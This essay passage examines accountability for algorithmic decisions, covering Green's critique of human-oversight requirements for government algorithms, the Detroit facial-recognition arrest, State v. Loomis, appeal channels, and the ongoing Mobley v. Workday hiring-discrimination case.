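The strongest reply is that a company can pay without any person having to answer. The French appeal court fined Air France and Airbus the maximum of €225,000 each, less than €1,000 per death from each company. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash, wants the executives of the time to go to prison, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). A court that rules only on the company can't imprison them.

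His objection shows that corporate liability may be too weak, but not that no one can be held responsible. A court can make a company disclose records, pay more or change a procedure, and a company can name in advance the executive responsible for a tool. The original argument is still partly right, since no one person may deserve all the blame for a bad decision. This is common when many people contribute to a harm, with or without software.

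### When oversight protects the tool

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws requiring human oversight often worsen the problem they appear to solve by naming somebody who is responsible. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

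Green objects first that people are poor at overseeing these tools. Most of the studies he cites found that people struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones and often override the wrong ones. He also objects that the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look safe to adopt and gives its makers someone to blame when it fails. Leaders can praise the tool for being more accurate than people, then defend it by pointing to the people who check it.

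Green illustrates this with a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on an incorrect match from facial recognition software. The vendors blamed the officers, while the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to deploy it.

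Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but better detectives could not make such a tool reliable. Suppose that detectives reject 90% of the software's wrong matches and keep all the right ones. Out of 100 matches, about ten wrong ones and four right ones would remain, so roughly 70% of the people they pursued would still be the wrong people.

Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is acceptable only when it changes nothing, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

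His alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |
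| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | Only people decide |

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must first show that they can through experiments, preferably with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

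This proposal addresses the fourth premise, because the people who choose a tool would have to sign for that choice. But it could reproduce the original problem at a higher level. Councillors may approve a 200-page report without reading it, and an agency could then cite their vote in its defence. The proposal is also designed for public agencies. A private employer could ask its board to approve a hiring tool, but rejected applicants don't elect the board.

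### Keeping a channel of appeal

One reply to Green is that taking people out of the process also takes away the person an applicant can appeal to. If a score threshold determines who is rejected, someone with a career gap has no recruiter to whom he can explain that he was caring for his mother.

Green says that leaving algorithms to operate alone is "certainly not" the answer, but he doubts that reviews after the decision offer much protection. The person harmed has to request one, may not know how, and can suffer the consequences while waiting. The families suing over nH Predict allege that very few patients appealed but most appeals succeeded. If so, the low number of appeals would support Green, and the success rate would support his critics.

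Green's evidence about poor overrides applies less well to appeals. Most of it concerns people judging an output using the information already in front of them, whereas an appeal can bring in a fact that neither the tool nor the first reviewer had. An employer could stop collecting four-second signatures and spend the time on appeals, but its decisions would then more clearly be solely automated, and it would have the legal duties that apply to such decisions. It should also send the results of successful appeals to whoever sets the threshold, because an appeal alone corrects one rejection but doesn't stop the tool from repeating the mistake.

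### Mobley v. Workday

A case in California tests whether the company that supplies the tool must answer as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The hour proves little, since a person could have made the decision in the afternoon and software could have sent it at night. In February 2023 he sued Workday, claiming that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

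Workday's defence resembles the fourth premise. The company has told the court that it only supplies software, and a spokesperson said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). The court dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead. She accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to it, and federal discrimination laws count an employer's agent as an employer. Without that theory, Mobley might have had to sue each employer separately, with a single rejection as his evidence against each. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

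In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action, which allows other applicants in a similar position to join (Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025)). In March 2026, she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, the trade news site HR Dive reported.

Under two June 2026 rulings, Workday doesn't have to give the plaintiffs data from its own bias tests, because attorney-client privilege covers them, but it must produce certain equal-opportunity records. The court thought those records relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A vendor may therefore have to answer for its tool in court without being required to reveal the tests that would best explain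 what the tool does.

On June 22, Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin dismissed some other claims, including one about discrimination against Asian Americans that the plaintiffs had not added properly. On July 6, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on age discrimination (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The case stayed in her court, and its central allegations were still unproven.

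The rulings decide less than some headlines suggest. On a motion to dismiss, a judge considers whether the plaintiff would have a claim if everything in the complaint were true. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Bussing, describes such a motion as a legal "So what?" Lin has not found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent, and she has not decided how many of the rejections came from the software and how many from recruiters. Other federal courts don't have to follow her view of when a vendor is an agent. A judgment against Workday also wouldn't release the employers from liability, because Workday could be their agent only if they had handed it part of their hiring.
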